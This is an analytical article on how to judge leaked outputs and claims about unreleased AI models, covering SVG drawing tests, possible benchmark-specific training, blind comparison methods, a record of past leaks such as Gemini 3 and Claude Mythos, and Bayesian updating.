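The "lab" part is how well a company's model draws in general, and the "pair" part is how hard each of the 48 combinations is for all labs. The three boosts are separate for each lab and apply only to the relevant drawings. Suppose the average lab scores 3.5 for the pelican on a bicycle and one lab scores 4.2, a lead of 0.7 points. If 0.4 of that lead comes from being better at everything and 0.1 from being better at pelicans, the remaining 0.2 is the lab's boost for the exact combination.

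No lab had a significant boost for the combination. The largest was GLM-5.2's, at 0.35 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time (p = 0.12). The pelican boosts ranged from −0.11 to +0.14. Of the 21 estimates, only Gemini 3.5 Flash's boost of 0.27 for bicycles passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Chance should produce about one such result in 21 tests, and Gemini's result falls well short of the stricter threshold of about 0.002 that corrects for the number of tests.

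Castillo also looked for signs of a memorized picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other combination of animal and vehicle did so every time. But 81% of all the animals on bicycles faced right, and so did 78% of all the pelicans. Repeated details also appeared in combinations that nobody suspects a company of training for. Every picture of a flamingo on a boat included a sun, and 38% of the otters on planes wore scarves.

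### What the experiment could miss

The intervals around these estimates were wide, averaging about 0.6 points either way, according to Castillo. The published p-values imply narrower intervals for Gemini's bicycle boost (about 0.23) and GLM's boost for the combination (about 0.44), so some of the others must be wider than 0.6. With an interval of 0.6 points either way, the experiment would detect a true boost of 0.6 only about half the time. A boost would have to be nearly 0.9 points, which is large on a five-point scale, to be detected four times in five. A company could therefore have gained half a point by training for the test without Castillo noticing.

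The interval is wide mainly because each lab's estimate for pelicans on bicycles depends on just three drawings. Halving it would take roughly four times as many drawings of that combination only, or nine more from each of the seven models. At about 8 cents an image, those 63 extra drawings would cost around $5, compared with about $80 for the whole experiment.

The regression also can't detect training for the pelican if all seven labs did it equally, because it compares each lab with the average lab. It would treat the benefit as part of the pair's difficulty, however many drawings were added. To test for this, an analyst could run the same grid on models from before October 2024, which can't have been trained for Willison's test, and see whether the pelican on a bicycle has risen in the ranking since then.

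Castillo relied on a single AI judge and didn't check whether it would give the same scores twice. The judge also comes from the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models tested. If it favors OpenAI's style, it would raise all of Terra's scores but leave the differences between Terra's own drawings unchanged. It would be a bigger problem if the judge couldn't tell a good beak from a bad one, because that would add noise and make a real boost harder to find.

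An analyst can check a judge against human ratings. *SVGauge* (2025) provides ratings for 333 prompts, each with about eight drawings by different models. The drawings come from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so an analyst can use the ratings to test whether a judge can tell a decent drawing from a bad one, but not whether it can choose between two very good ones.

Despite these limits, the experiment is good evidence against crude cheating, in which a model learns one picture and little else. Willison, who would have enjoyed catching a company cheating, called the experiment an "excellent piece of work" (Willison, 2026, *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*).

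### Training on SVG in general

A company that wanted better drawings would have little reason to train on pelicans alone. It could train on thousands of subjects, which would raise the scores in all 48 cells. In Castillo's regression, this would look the same as a model that is good at everything. Castillo accepts this objection, calls the practice "SVGmaxxing", and considers it the more plausible story.

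Castillo writes that Google does this openly, but Google's public statements are mostly promotional. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page advertises the model's ability to turn static SVGs into animations. When Google released the model in February 2026, Jeff Dean, one of Gemini's leaders, posted a video with a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and a turtle on a skateboard. In a blog post, the software vendor ChatGPT to Notion names Google researcher Jiao Sun as the developer of Gemini 3.1's SVG generation. All of this suggests that Google worked on SVG deliberately, but none of it describes any training. Willison praised Dean's video but later thought there was a chance that Google had optimized Gemini for "any combination of an animal on a vehicle".

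Such training works. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried it on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favors the ones that score well. The model wrote an SVG for each caption, a program checked that the file would display, and a second AI model scored how well the picture matched the caption, so nobody had to supply correct drawings. The training set had about 95,000 examples, and the reward depended only on drawing skill.

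Training raised the small Qwen model's score on the 3,200 prompts from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100, ahead of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, which scored 57.4. The paper's summary describes the trained model as "on par with frontier systems", which is too generous, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking scored 84.8. Someone who judged the two models only by their drawings might still have chosen Qwen over DeepSeek-R1 to write software, even though DeepSeek-R1 was the obvious choice.

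The training also taught the model to split objects into more parts, for example building a motorcycle from eight parts instead of four, and to add plausible details that nobody had asked for, such as sprinkles on a cake. Details like these attract attention in a leaked drawing, but they can come from training on drawings, so they aren't good evidence that a model is more intelligent.

### Does drawing predict anything else?

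The best case for SVG as a general test comes from the same paper. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that models' scores lined up with their "perceived general capabilities", especially in coding, and concluded that SVG generation is a reliable indicator of broader competence. This is a loose comparison of rankings, since the general capabilities are only "perceived". OpenAI's o1 is an exception, scoring 46.7, slightly below the older GPT-4o at 48.3, although o1 was much better at math and programming. The Qwen model they trained themselves is a bigger exception.

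*SVGenius* (2025) tested 22 models on understanding, editing and generating SVG at several levels of complexity. The results help show where a model's drawing fails, but not how well its drawing predicts its other abilities. Nobody seems to have published a correlation between SVG scores and scores on other tests for late-2026 models.

Willison's experience is the longest informal record. For about the first year, better models tended to draw better pelicans. Then, in April 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7 (The PM Archive's *Simon Willison's Newsletter*, 2026). In July, Willison (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* that the connection had been "mostly severed". GLM-5.2 was drawing better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, but Willison didn't believe it was as good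 a model as Fable. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can keep using tools reliably through a long task, which Willison now considers most important.

One plausible explanation is that early models failed at basics, such as writing valid code and keeping coordinates consistent, and that these skills improved along with everything else. Most leading models have now mastered them, as Castillo's 11 retries in more than a thousand drawings suggest. The remaining differences between their drawings depend more on taste, special training and effort. PlayCode's *MacBook SVG Benchmark* (2026), a software vendor's comparison of 40 models, now uses the pelican only as a control that every model passes.

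Effort alone can make an enormous difference. Willison gave Fable 5.1 the pelican prompt at each of its five reasoning settings:

| Setting | Tokens written | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,998 | 24 seconds | $0.10 |
| Medium | 1,977 | 23 seconds | $0.10 |
| High | 2,612 | 30 seconds | $0.13 |
| Extra high | 36,767 | 7 minutes 51 seconds | $1.83 |
| Max | 65,927 | 13 minutes 54 seconds | $3.30 |

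The first three drawings looked much alike, but the last was the best pelican Willison had seen from any Anthropic model. If a leaked drawing comes from an unreleased model at its highest effort setting and the comparison comes from a released model at its default, the effort setting may explain most of the difference.

Pelican drawings may still be useful for comparing models from the same company. GPT-6 Astra drew a better pelican at its lowest setting, for less than 10 cents, than GPT-5.6 Sol did at any setting, and Astra was also stronger in other ways. Such comparisons hold more things constant, although a company can add SVG training between versions. It is therefore more useful to compare a leaked Gemini drawing with the previous Gemini's than with Claude's.

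### A test to run

Someone with access to an unreleased model, such as a stealth model on an open platform, can run a better test than asking it to draw a pelican or a controller. They can ask for many subjects that no company could have prepared for, and hide from the judges which model drew each one.

The analyst can combine six subjects with six actions to make 36 prompts. *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026), a site that Claude Fable 5.1 built and Tom Gally paid for, has good examples, such as an octopus operating a pipe organ and a chameleon tuning a grand piano. Those prompts are now public, so the analyst should invent new ones and keep them private until the test is over. The analyst should also check them for ambiguous words. When Castillo wrote "plane" instead of "airplane", some models drew an animal standing on a flat surface.

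If the leaked graphic shows an Xbox controller, the analyst should include one in the test, along with a few objects that are equally intricate but have fewer icons online, such as a sewing machine or an accordion.

*Every model should draw each prompt five times.* The comparison should include the best released models and the unreleased model's predecessor. All of them should get the same wording, no tools, and similar reasoning effort. On Gally's site, the octopus took GPT-6 Astra over two minutes and cost $0.37, while Fable 5.1's cost $0.79. At those prices, 180 drawings would cost about $67 with GPT-6 Astra and $142 with Fable 5.1.

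To have the drawings scored blind, the analyst should turn every file into an image of the same size, remove the names, shuffle the images and show them in pairs to several judges. The judges should say which drawing matches the prompt better and, separately, which looks nicer, because a model may have learned to add details like sunsets and scarves without learning to put the feet in the right place.

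The analyst should count each of the 36 combinations once, recording only which model won most of its five comparisons, because five drawings of the same octopus aren't independent tests. If one model wins at least 25 of the 36, luck is an unlikely explanation, because two equally good models would produce a lead that large only about 3% of the time.

If the new model draws a much better controller but is no better at sewing machines, it was probably trained on a lot of controllers. If it does better across the whole grid, it is better at SVG, but the reason could still be special training. To check, the analyst can ask for the same scenes in another drawing language, such as PostScript, and add some programming tasks that involve no pictures. A lead that shrinks in PostScript and vanishes in the programming tasks would suggest SVG training, while one that holds up in all three would be much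 better evidence of a stronger model.

Most leaks don't allow this much access. Visitors to Arena can submit one prompt from the grid each time the anonymous model might appear, and a group of them could cover the whole grid if they agreed to report every result. An analyst who has only a leaked picture and its prompt can ask each of the best released models for ten drawings at the highest setting, pick each model's best, and mix these with the leaked one. Picking the best is fair because whoever posted the leak probably did the same. If the judges don't prefer the leaked drawing, it gives no reason to think the unreleased model draws better than the released ones.

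## Comparing past leaks with the models later released

Once a company releases the model behind a leak, anyone can check whether the leak was right. People rarely do, because by then they can use the model itself and have lost interest in the leak. But to judge a new leak, a forecaster needs a record of how often similar ones turned out to be true.

An analyst should start the record before the release, or people will reinterpret vague claims to fit whatever came out. On the day of the leak, the analyst should save a copy of the post and write down the poster's claims, the model people think produced the output, and a deadline for deciding whether they were right, such as 90 days. After the release, the analyst adds which model it actually was, how many days after the leak it came out, and whether it gives a similar result from the same prompt.

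This last check takes many attempts. Suppose the leaked game was a lucky result that the model produces 5% of the time. Even if the company releases the same model, there is a 60% chance that ten new attempts all fail, and it takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. So a few failed attempts don't show that the company made the model worse.

### Gemini 3

On 2 October 2025, 47 days before the release, a user posted a PlayStation controller and credited it to Gemini 3.0 Pro. The name wasn't hard to guess after Gemini 2.5. Guessing the release date was harder, and a leak that month gave 22 October, which was 27 days too early. Google hasn't confirmed that any of the controllers came from Gemini 3, so the attribution is probable but unproven.

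A much better leak came on 18 November, the day of the release. A user called cheaty found the model card, the developer's document describing the model and its test results, on a Google server. In *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch* (2025), BGR considered it genuine because cheaty had posted the address and an archived copy, but warned that Google might still change the scores.

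The main scores in the leaked Gemini 3 Pro model card matched those Google published at launch. *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (Kellogg, 2025) includes a transcript of the card and, added later, the chart from Google's launch announcement. Both give Gemini 3 Pro 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, 91.9% on a science test called GPQA Diamond and 31.1% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. They also agree on all nine scores for other models that appear in both. This mostly shows that the document was real; it doesn't verify the scores, because both sets came from Google. However, *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that ARC Prize independently confirmed the 31.1%.

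The card also lets us check the inference many people had drawn from the SVGs, that the model would be strong at coding. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in software projects, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2%, far above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59.6% but slightly below GPT-5.1's 76.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 77.2%. People who saw the controller drawings were therefore right if they expected a big improvement on Google's previous model, but not if they expected the best model for fixing software, at least on this test. One of the largest gains was in understanding what is on a computer screen, where the score rose from 11.4% to 72.7%, and the drawings could not have revealed that ability.

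Overall, Gemini 3 lived up to the excitement. Albergotti (2025), in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*, reported that it beat OpenAI's top models on several major benchmarks. Dan Hendrycks, who had just published a new leaderboard of AI models, called it "the largest leap in a long time".

Some users nevertheless came to believe that Google had "nerfed" the model, or deliberately made it weaker. In *Gemini 3 review after 1 month*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, one user remembered a few wonderful weeks after the launch and wrote that "around mid-December, it just totally became borderline unusable". The user guessed that Google had sacrificed quality to save money. Another thought that Google had damaged Gemini 3 Pro to make its cheaper Flash model look better.

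These complaints are poor evidence that the October checkpoint was better than the released model. The first user was happy with the released model for weeks, so any decline came later. Google might have changed a setting or the software around the model, or the user might have moved on to harder tasks. To find out, somebody would have needed to save prompts and answers in October, rerun the prompts in November and December, and have judges compare the answers without knowing their dates. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

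Even if Google had released the October checkpoint unchanged, many people would have been disappointed, because they would have compared their own first attempts with the best drawings anyone had gotten from it. The reasoning setting could widen this gap. Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which makes the model reason for much longer, raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31.1% to 45.1% at about 100 times the cost. A user comparing a Deep Think answer with an ordinary one might easily conclude that they came from different models.

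### Claude Mythos

The leak of Anthropic's draft blog post on 26 March 2026 is easier to evaluate because the draft made specific claims and outsiders later tested some of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) compared the draft's two versions. One called the model Mythos and the other Capybara, though the subtitle of the Capybara version still said Claude Mythos. Anthropic apparently hadn't settled on a name.

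Anthropic confirmed that the model existed, but a spokesperson described it more cautiously than the company had in the draft. In the draft, Anthropic had called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The spokesperson told Nolan about "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity" and didn't compare it with other companies' models. People who reported that Anthropic had confirmed the leak were right about the model and its general direction, but the company hadn't confirmed the claimed lead in cyber capabilities.

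Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, 12 days after the leak, and offered it only to selected organizations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had already tested it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the hardest exercise the model completed was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish a second exercise, Cooling Tower.

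AISI then received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since a standard test for small samples gives p = 0.37. Finishing Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, is better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger.

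The difference between the checkpoints caused a public misunderstanding. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and some people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. It found that the early checkpoint, the one the critics had results for, was very close to GPT-5.5, but that the version Anthropic's partners received in April was stronger. It put that version about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

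Epoch AI also distinguished between exploiting known software weaknesses and finding new ones, which the draft had lumped together. Its index mostly measures the first ability, where the improvement was large. It was less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding new weaknesses. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations rose sharply in April and May, but people were also searching much harder, because Anthropic's program for its partners included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The maintainers of curl, a code library that experts had already checked very thoroughly, received results from Mythos Preview that contained one minor flaw and four false alarms.

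| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic's statement after the leak | What became known later |
|---|---|---|
| "Dramatically higher scores" than Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity | "Meaningful advances" | 22 of 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, against 16 for Opus 4.6 |
| "Far ahead of any other AI model" in cybersecurity | No comparison with rivals | Well ahead at exploiting flaws, unclear at finding them, according to Epoch AI |
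| Very expensive to run | Not mentioned | More than twice the price of the model that replaced it |
| Early access for organizations that defend software | Testing with a small group of customers | Available from 7 April to selected organizations |

The draft was therefore largely accurate, though much of it was too vague to be proved wrong. "Dramatically higher" could describe a gain of 5 points or 50. AISI's exercises had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they did not test Anthropic's warning in the draft that models would soon exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond.

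### Claude-oceanus-v1-p

On 3 June 2026, the name claude-oceanus-v1-p appeared in the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers. TestingCatalog (2026) reported that red teamers, who probe models for dangerous behavior, had gained access at about the same time. Users then began posting outputs. Chetaslua shared a detailed 3D scene built with Three.js and said the model had made it "in like 5 minutes" at a low reasoning setting. Another user, can, posted a drawing as one of the "first confirmed public outputs from Mythos" and said it was better than Gemini's SVGs, but didn't say who had confirmed it.

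TestingCatalog thought the outputs looked much better than those of current models but added that nobody had independently confirmed anything. VPNCentral's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* pointed out that Anthropic hadn't announced a model called Oceanus.

On 9 June, six days after the name Oceanus appeared, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected organizations. Anthropic didn't mention Oceanus in the announcement. Oceanus was probably a checkpoint of this model, given how well the timing and description fit, but that is still an inference.

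The timing predictions were unusually good. On 4 June, leo (2026), in *Anthropic is gearing up for the public launch of a new version*, wrote that Anthropic's red-teaming programs usually start about seven days before a launch, which pointed to 10 June, one day off the actual launch date. TestingCatalog used a similar rule, that a launch follows red-team access by a week or two. That rule implied 10 to 17 June, but TestingCatalog predicted the second half of the month.

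leo also said that the new model was better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own description was more modest, "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than, Mythos Preview in most cases", at less than half the price.

It's harder to say whether the posted outputs were typical. In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, Willison (2026), who had no early access, called the model "something of a beast" after about five and a half hours with it on release day, but also found it slow and expensive. This supports the general impression of a very strong model, but not the claim that it makes such scenes in five minutes. By July, Willison thought that GLM-5.2 drew better pelicans than Fable 5. That doesn't contradict can, who had compared the drawing only with Gemini's, but it suggests that Anthropic's lead in SVG was small or brief.

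Running the Oceanus prompts again on Fable 5 would have answered the question directly, and TestingCatalog's account had posted what seems to be one of those prompts. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, a scene that took 20,000 tokens would cost $1, so 59 attempts would cost $59. There seems to be no published record of anyone running this test.

### Nine more leaks

The other cases vary more. In February 2025, visitors to Arena noticed two strong anonymous models called chocolate and kiwi. TestingCatalog (2025) listed xAI's Grok 3, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 3.5 as candidates. Some clues were misleading: one user reported an answer that identified the model as Claude, and TestingCatalog thought the SVGs resembled those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February and confirmed that chocolate was an early version of it. The origin of kiwi is unresolved.

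Google may have released the February 2026 Gemini checkpoint as Gemini 3.1 Pro later that month, but it hasn't confirmed the connection. The article on longform.social had compared the checkpoint with other models under the label "Gemini 3 Pro GA". VentureBeat noted that Google had never before given a Gemini model a "point one" update, so anyone guessing the name from Google's past releases would have been wrong.

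In April 2026, several users of OpenAI's Codex briefly saw a menu of internal models. The list reported by PiunikaWeb (2026) included GPT-5.5, oai-2.1, arcanine and several checkpoints called glacier-alpha. Some people managed to use GPT-5.5 before OpenAI closed the menu, and one said the model took three minutes to fix a problem that had held them up for four hours. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the next day (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026).

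It is still unclear what Arcanine was. KOCPC reported that its description in the menu mentioned a "legendary appetite for starchy foods", which many people took as a reference to Spud, another OpenAI code name. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identifies Spud as GPT-5.5, but the menu listed GPT-5.5 and Arcanine separately. Arcanine could have been another version of GPT-5.5, a successor or an unrelated experiment, and the description isn't enough to tell which.

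People also claimed that OpenAI had been secretly giving some users Spud when they selected GPT-5.4 Pro. Universe of AI's *OpenAI's next model is already out. Nobody officially announced it* described a "fully playable Minecraft-style game" made from a single prompt. The evidence for the switch was that answers seemed faster and better, and that an OpenAI employee had said the team was watching feedback. OpenAI later released a model under the name the newsletter expected, GPT-5.5 Pro, but this doesn't show which model made the game.

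The "Gemini 3.2 Flash" sightings of May 2026 have an even weaker source. AInauten's *Google’s Unreleased Gemini 3.2 Flash Just Surfaced Online* summarizes an article from Geeky Gadgets, which relied on Universe of AI. It places the model on the "Eleuther AI Arena", apparently a mix-up between Arena and EleutherAI, a separate research group. By July, Castillo was testing a Gemini 3.5 Flash, which may have been the same model under another name, but no one has established that.

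The table leaves out the leaks of November 2026, which are too recent to judge. "Probable" means the timing and description fit but the developer hasn't confirmed the connection.

| Leak | Claim about its ability | Leading guess | Released as | Days until release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-chatbot, April 2024 | Not recorded | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | About 14 | Confirmed |
| chocolate, February 2025 | Better than most models on Arena; it took first place | Grok 3, o3 or Opus 3.5 | Grok 3 | 9 | Confirmed |
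| kiwi, February 2025 | Among the best on Arena; not checked | Grok 3 mini, o3 or Opus 3.5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unresolved |
| Controller drawings, October 2025 | Excellent SVGs; prompt not rerun | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 47 | Probable |
| Gemini 3 model card, November 2025 | Benchmark scores; the launch figures matched | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | Confirmed |
| Gemini checkpoint, February 2026 | Excellent SVGs and interfaces; prompt not rerun | Update to Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 at most | Probable |
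| Hunter Alpha, March 2026 | A trillion parameters; roughly correct | DeepSeek V4 | MiMo-V2-Pro | 7 | Confirmed |
| Mythos draft, March 2026 | Far ahead in cybersecurity; partly confirmed | Claude Mythos | Claude Mythos Preview | 12, for selected organizations | Confirmed |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, April 2026 | Faster and better at web design; prompts not rerun | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 1 | Confirmed |
| Arcanine, April 2026 | None | A relative of Spud | Unknown | Unknown | Unresolved |
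| "Gemini 3.2 Flash", May 2026 | Strong SVGs, code and 3D; not checked | Gemini 3.2 Flash | Unknown | Unknown | Unresolved |
| claude-oceanus-v1-p, June 2026 | Much better 3D scenes and SVGs; prompts not rerun | New version of Mythos | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 6 | Probable |

### Three kinds of accuracy

A leak can be right about a model's upcoming release, its name, or its capability. People often assume that a leak that was right about one of these was right about all three.

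These leaks were most reliable as signs that a model was coming. In the nine confirmed or probable cases, a new model arrived within seven weeks. But companies release models so often that this isn't always impressive. If a company launches a model every 60 days on average, at random times, the chance of a launch in any given 47 days is 54%, even without a leak. The chance in any given six days is only about 10%, so leo's prediction about Oceanus deserves more credit than a prediction in early October 2025 that Gemini 3 was coming.

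Names were right when they came from a company's own documents or software and unreliable when people guessed them from outputs. Among the six confirmed cases, the Gemini model card, the Mythos draft and the Codex menu all gave the correct name. The guesses from outputs were wrong about the product for gpt2-chatbot, wrong about the company for Hunter Alpha, and divided among three companies for chocolate. If the source of a name made no difference, a split this clean among six cases would turn up one time in 20. Adding Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha, which analysts traced to the right company, would make the guesses look more accurate.

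There is much less evidence about capability, because outsiders have checked the claims in only three cases. Voters on Arena ranked chocolate first, ARC Prize confirmed one of the scores on the Gemini card, and AISI and Epoch AI supported part of the Mythos draft. All three claims held up reasonably well, but three successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

None of the three was a game or drawing posted online, and nobody has reported whether a released model could reproduce a leak of that kind from the same prompt. The success of the Mythos draft is therefore little help in judging whether to believe a spectacular clip. A forecaster can use the table to estimate whether a leaked model exists and roughly when it will appear, but not how often a leaked game shows what the released model will do.

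The most precise leaks tended to come closest to launch. The Gemini card listed exact scores on launch day, and the Codex menu showed a name one day before. The main exception is the Mythos draft, which contained detailed claims 12 days early. Forecasters who want months of warning have to rely on vaguer evidence.

### What can change before release

A developer can change a model for better or worse between a leak and its release. Later builds of Hunter Alpha and Mythos Preview were stronger, while the public version of Llama 4 lacked the customization that had pleased Arena's voters.

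Safeguards can make a released model worse at some tasks even if its weights stay the same. The best measurement of this comes from Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew and later released again with a stricter cybersecurity filter. When the filter flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compared the two releases on Mercor's own benchmarks and reported that the software engineering score fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%.

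Nearly all of the loss came from finding faults from the records that running software produces, where Fable 5's score dropped from 69.7% to 50.3%. Its score dropped only from 61.3% to 59.3% on connecting pieces of software, and from 43.6% to 43.3% on a separate test of professional office work. A programmer who spent all day tracking down faults could reasonably have complained that Anthropic had made the model much worse, while a consultant would not have noticed a difference.

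Mercor compared two public releases, but the same thing can happen between a checkpoint and a launch. Red teamers and early customers may use a model before all its safeguards are in place. The effect on games and drawings should usually be small, because few requests for them look like hacking. Anthropic said at the first launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to Opus. Anyone who reruns a leaked prompt should still check which model produced the answer, and Fable 5 users are notified when a switch has happened.

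Users who suspect that a company has made a model cheaper may well be right, but cutting costs doesn't necessarily weaken a model either. In the Mythos draft, Anthropic wrote that it was working to make the model much more efficient before any general release. Mythos 5 then cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview and, by Anthropic's account, was at least as good in most cases.

### Why the record looks better than it should

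People remember correct leaks more often than wrong ones. Suppose 40 of 100 leaks are correct, and people remember 90% of the correct ones but only 20% of the wrong ones. They will remember 36 correct leaks and 12 wrong ones, and believe that leaks are right three times in four. The table has the same problem, because a case is much easier to find if news sites wrote about it again after the release.

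Failures are also hard to recognize, because companies almost never announce that they have abandoned a checkpoint. The deadline keeps leaks about these checkpoints from staying unresolved forever. If a leak counts as a miss when nobody has tied it to a released model within 90 days, then kiwi, Arcanine and "Gemini 3.2 Flash" are misses. The table then has nine successes in 12 at identifying a coming model, or six if only confirmed cases count. Some of these misses may be unfair, because a checkpoint can be real and impressive even if the company never releases it. "Never released" should therefore be recorded separately from "fake" whenever there is enough evidence to tell them apart.

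Vague claims create the opposite error, because people can match a newly released model to any earlier leak from the same company. If Anthropic had released a small, cheap model on 9 June, some people would probably have decided that it was Oceanus, and others that the real Oceanus was still to come. Writing down a specific guess in advance, such as "a new version of Mythos, by 17 June", makes this harder.

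The cases aren't independent either. The drawings and the model card both concern Gemini 3, and a few accounts supply many of the leaks. PiunikaWeb's article on the Codex menu used a screenshot from the account marmaduke091. The same account, under the name "can", posted the supposed Mythos drawing in June. Some of these accounts also have a reason to keep readers excited. Chetaslua, for example, ended a post about two new OpenAI checkpoints by inviting readers to join a chat server.

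It therefore helps to keep a separate record for each source and each kind of claim. The Codex screenshot was accurate, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a day later. That is a good reason to take the same account's next menu screenshot seriously, but a much weaker reason to believe its claims about which model made a drawing, because copying a name from a menu is far easier than working out where a drawing came from.

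## Turning the checks into a probability

These checks usually leave an analyst with several partial answers. For example, the output probably came from the right company, but nobody knows how many attempts it took. The analyst can use Bayes' rule to combine these answers with what they believed beforehand.

The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it's true divided by the probability that it's false, so 75% means odds of 3, and 50% means odds of 1, or "even odds". Then

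posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The probability of a claim equals its odds divided by one plus its odds. If someone gives a claim a 20% chance, their prior odds are 0.25. Evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false multiplies those odds by 4, giving posterior odds of 1, or a probability of 50%.

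People tend to forget the second half of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is false. Suppose somebody posts a stunning game and credits it to an unreleased model, and the claim is that this model is much better at making games than any released model. In the week before a big launch, many people would like to make such a post. If one would appear with probability 0.95 when the claim is true and 0.9 when it's false, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so the post raises a 50% probability only to about 51%, even though the game is stunning. These figures are illustrative, as is every probability in this section that doesn't come from a named source.

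A clip can appear in several ways even if the new model is no great advance. Released models may already make such games, the poster may have kept the best of many attempts, or a person may have helped or named the wrong model. If these routes would independently produce the clip with probabilities of 12%, 12% and 9%, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.91, or about 0.3. Proving which model made the game, and that nobody helped it, would rule out the 9% route but lower this chance only to 0.23.

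### The "Claude Fable 5.5" clips

On 1 November 2026, a developer called notjazii posted a 92-second video of a Minecraft-style game and credited it to Claude Fable 5.5, a model that Anthropic hadn't announced. 爱范儿's *一夜之间，GPT-6.2 Astra 和 Fable 5.5 双双曝光，AI 圈疯狂 11 月要来了* (2026) describes a player exploring forests, caves and a desert river, with a pickaxe, a row of items and an inventory sorted by category. According to notjazii, the model made the game from one prompt in one to two hours.

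More clips followed, including ones of a sailing ship and a sports car. The most popular was a 66-second animated film with its own music. Chetaslua, who posted it, said the model had written and run code for about 2 hours and 40 minutes, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5.5实测曝光* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技.

None of the videos that 爱范儿 covered came with a full prompt, logs or source code. Viewers could rely only on the claims of the people who posted them about which model had made each video, how long the model took and whether it had succeeded on the first try.

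Another of notjazii's videos was more useful, because it compared Fable 5.5 with a publicly released baseline, Claude Opus 5.5, on the same prompts. Opus 5.5 mostly produced pretty scenery, such as a lake and a park in changing seasons. Fable 5.5 produced a city growing building by building, an erupting volcano and a rocket launch. However, notjazii chose the prompts and decided which results to post.

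On 13 October, the name also appeared briefly in a price file in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to many companies' models. The entry listed claude-fable-5-5 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Three days later, 新智元's *突发！Fable 5.5现身Azure，硬刚谷歌新模型* (2026) reported that the model was in Azure's own catalog and marked as generally available. This may be a second sighting or a retelling of the first. On 1 November, a user found "Mythos 5.5" in the code of Anthropic's page about Mythos, the restricted version of Fable. Chetaslua counted six mentions, all normally hidden from visitors, while the visible text still described Mythos 5.1. Another user soon reported that Anthropic had removed the mentions.

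These traces were decent evidence that Anthropic was preparing a new model. They did nothing to connect that model with the Minecraft game.

Eight days after the clip, Anthropic released a new Fable under a different name from the leaked one. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) listed prices of $8 for input and $40 for output, which were lower than the leaked price.

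### Why the name didn't match

The posters may have guessed the name. On 18 September, notjazii and Chetaslua noticed that Claude sometimes gave unexpected answers under the label Fable 5.1. They tested it by asking about "Tibo", the nickname of Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's Codex and is known for resetting users' limits after outages. 新智元's *Fable 5.5突袭上线！全网首测，真超级智能来了* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, reached through Anthropic's API, confused Sottiaux with another French developer, while the unidentified model recognised the joke.

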